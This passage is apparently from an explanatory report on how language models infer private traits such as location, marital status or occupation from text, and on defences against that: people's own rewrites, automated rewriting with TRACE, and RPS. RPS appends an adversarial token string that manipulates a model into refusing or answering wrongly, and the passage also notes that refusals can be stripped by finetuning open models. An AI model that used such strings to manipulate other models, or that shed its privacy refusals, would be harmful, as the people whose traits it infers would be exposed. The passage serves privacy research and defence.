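If the model predicts 20 percent on average, it is 10 points too low for vegetarians and 10 points too high for everyone else. Moving that average closer to one group's rate makes it less accurate for the other. The model therefore loses the most accuracy when the hidden trait matters most for the task. If diet were unrelated to anaemia, the clinic might lose very little accuracy, though it could still delete useful words that happen to correlate with diet.

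### Hiding clues in one's own text

People can also try to remove the clues before they post. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 240 American adults could do this. Each participant read four short synthetic comments and judged which of eight attributes, such as age or occupation, a language model could infer from each. Every comment gave away one attribute, which participants recognised 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random answers. They did best on location (67 percent) and worst on occupation (21 percent).

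The researchers then told participants the attribute and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. A language model tried to infer the attribute again from each rewrite, and only 28 percent of the rewrites stopped it. ChatGPT, with the same simple instructions, succeeded 50 percent of the time. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information, succeeded 24 percent of the time when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12 percent when it made them more general. Both Rescriber figures exclude the 22 percent of comments in which it found nothing to change.

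Many people changed the wrong words. One comment mentioned that the writer's MBA had helped their career. Changing "MBA" to "degree" worked, but deleting the reference to the career and keeping "MBA" didn't. ChatGPT made similar mistakes. In a comment about a ghost in the Munich Residenz, it replaced the building's name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls. A participant who changed the monarch to a man and the palace to a local ghost story spot hid the city.

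The researchers sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy, and some used more than one. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Strategy | Rewrites | Successful | Rough success rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or replacing words | 74 | 27 (37%) | 18% |
| Leaving something out | 41 | 26 (63%) | 40% |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 16 (67%) | 43% |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 10 (71%) | 49% |
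| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 7 (58%) | 35% |

The published success rates are too high because the researchers aimed to pick equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, although only 28 percent of all rewrites succeeded. The last column, which isn't from the paper, corrects for this by multiplying each strategy's odds of success by 0.38 ($0.276/0.724$). Paraphrasing clearly works worst, but the other strategies have too few examples to rank.

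People would probably do worse in ordinary life, because nobody tells them which attribute to hide. But the test counts some of the model's lucky guesses as failures to hide the attribute. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still answered that the writer was married, on the grounds that people with families often are. No rewriting can hide the base rate behind that guess.

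### Automatic rewriting and strings that cause refusals

Yan and colleagues automate the rewriting with TRACE. One model finds the words that contribute most to a guess, another writes out steps for inferring the attribute, and the rewriting model uses both to edit the text. Their second defence, RPS, leaves the text unchanged and adds a string of tokens at the end. A program changes the string at random, up to 10,000 times, until the guessing model begins its reply with words such as "I cannot".

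The table shows how often models inferred the right attribute from one set of synthetic comments, with GPT-3.5 doing the rewriting.

| Guessing model | Original text | Older rewriting method | TRACE | RPS | TRACE and RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.7% | 29.1% | 22.5% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 49.7% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 39.1% | 28.4% | – | – |
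| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 37.7% | 33.9% | – | – |

TRACE more than halved the accuracy of all four models. But when GPT-4o did the rewriting, the older method reduced GPT-4o's accuracy about as much as TRACE did (to 25.7 percent, compared with 26.7 percent for TRACE), so a better rewriting model may matter more than the new method. TRACE also lowers the quality of the text somewhat. A language model scored the rewritten texts between 81 and 87 out of 100 for meaning, readability and invented content.

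The RPS figures overstate the protection because Yan and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer, which lets accuracy fall near zero, below random guessing. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, the success rate on these comments is between 13 and 18 percent. RPS also requires the model's probabilities for each token, so the researchers couldn't apply it to GPT-4o or Gemini. Another open model, Qwen2.5-7B, tended to answer anyway, so they had to use a different string that steered it towards a wrong answer, which reduced its accuracy from 57.5 to 10.3 percent.

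The texts protected by RPS scored 98 percent for similarity to the originals because the method keeps every original word, along with every clue, and adds an odd string at the end. An attacker could probably defeat it by deleting the string. The strings transfer between related models. One that the researchers developed on three Llama models reduced the accuracy of a fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, from 54 percent to zero. But someone who posts a comment today can't know which model will process it in five years.

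### Refusals and limits on use

Developers could instead train chatbots to refuse when someone asks them to guess a stranger's religion or health. Yan and colleagues note that such requests look ordinary and don't trigger existing filters, and that developers can't remove the reasoning ability behind these guesses without making a model less useful. A chatbot that refused every guess about a person would also be useless to a doctor asking about a patient.

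Refusals can stop casual misuse of a company's chatbot, but they offer little protection against someone who downloads an open model and finetunes it to comply. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that even a well-meaning company can weaken a model's privacy safeguards without noticing. Any organisation that finetunes a chatbot should therefore retest it for privacy, using scenarios unrelated to the training data.

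Limits on use restrict what people may do with a prediction, wherever it came from. Unlike deletion and rewriting, they can protect the woman who never joined the forum. The EU's consent rule is one such limit. Mühlhoff would go further and let affected groups jointly exercise the rights that the GDPR gives to individuals, such as the rights to access data and have it corrected or deleted.

Feldman and colleagues' distinction between populations and individuals is a good starting point for polled models. A research group could agree to publish only percentages for large groups, compare them with a real survey, label generated texts as such, and never enter a named person's details. This would preserve almost everything that makes the method useful to social scientists.

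The main weakness of rules on using these predictions is that they are hard to enforce against individuals. Employers, insurers and police forces often have to keep records of their decisions, so an inspector can check whether they used a prediction. But a landlord who runs an open model on a home computer to ask about an applicant leaves hardly any trace.
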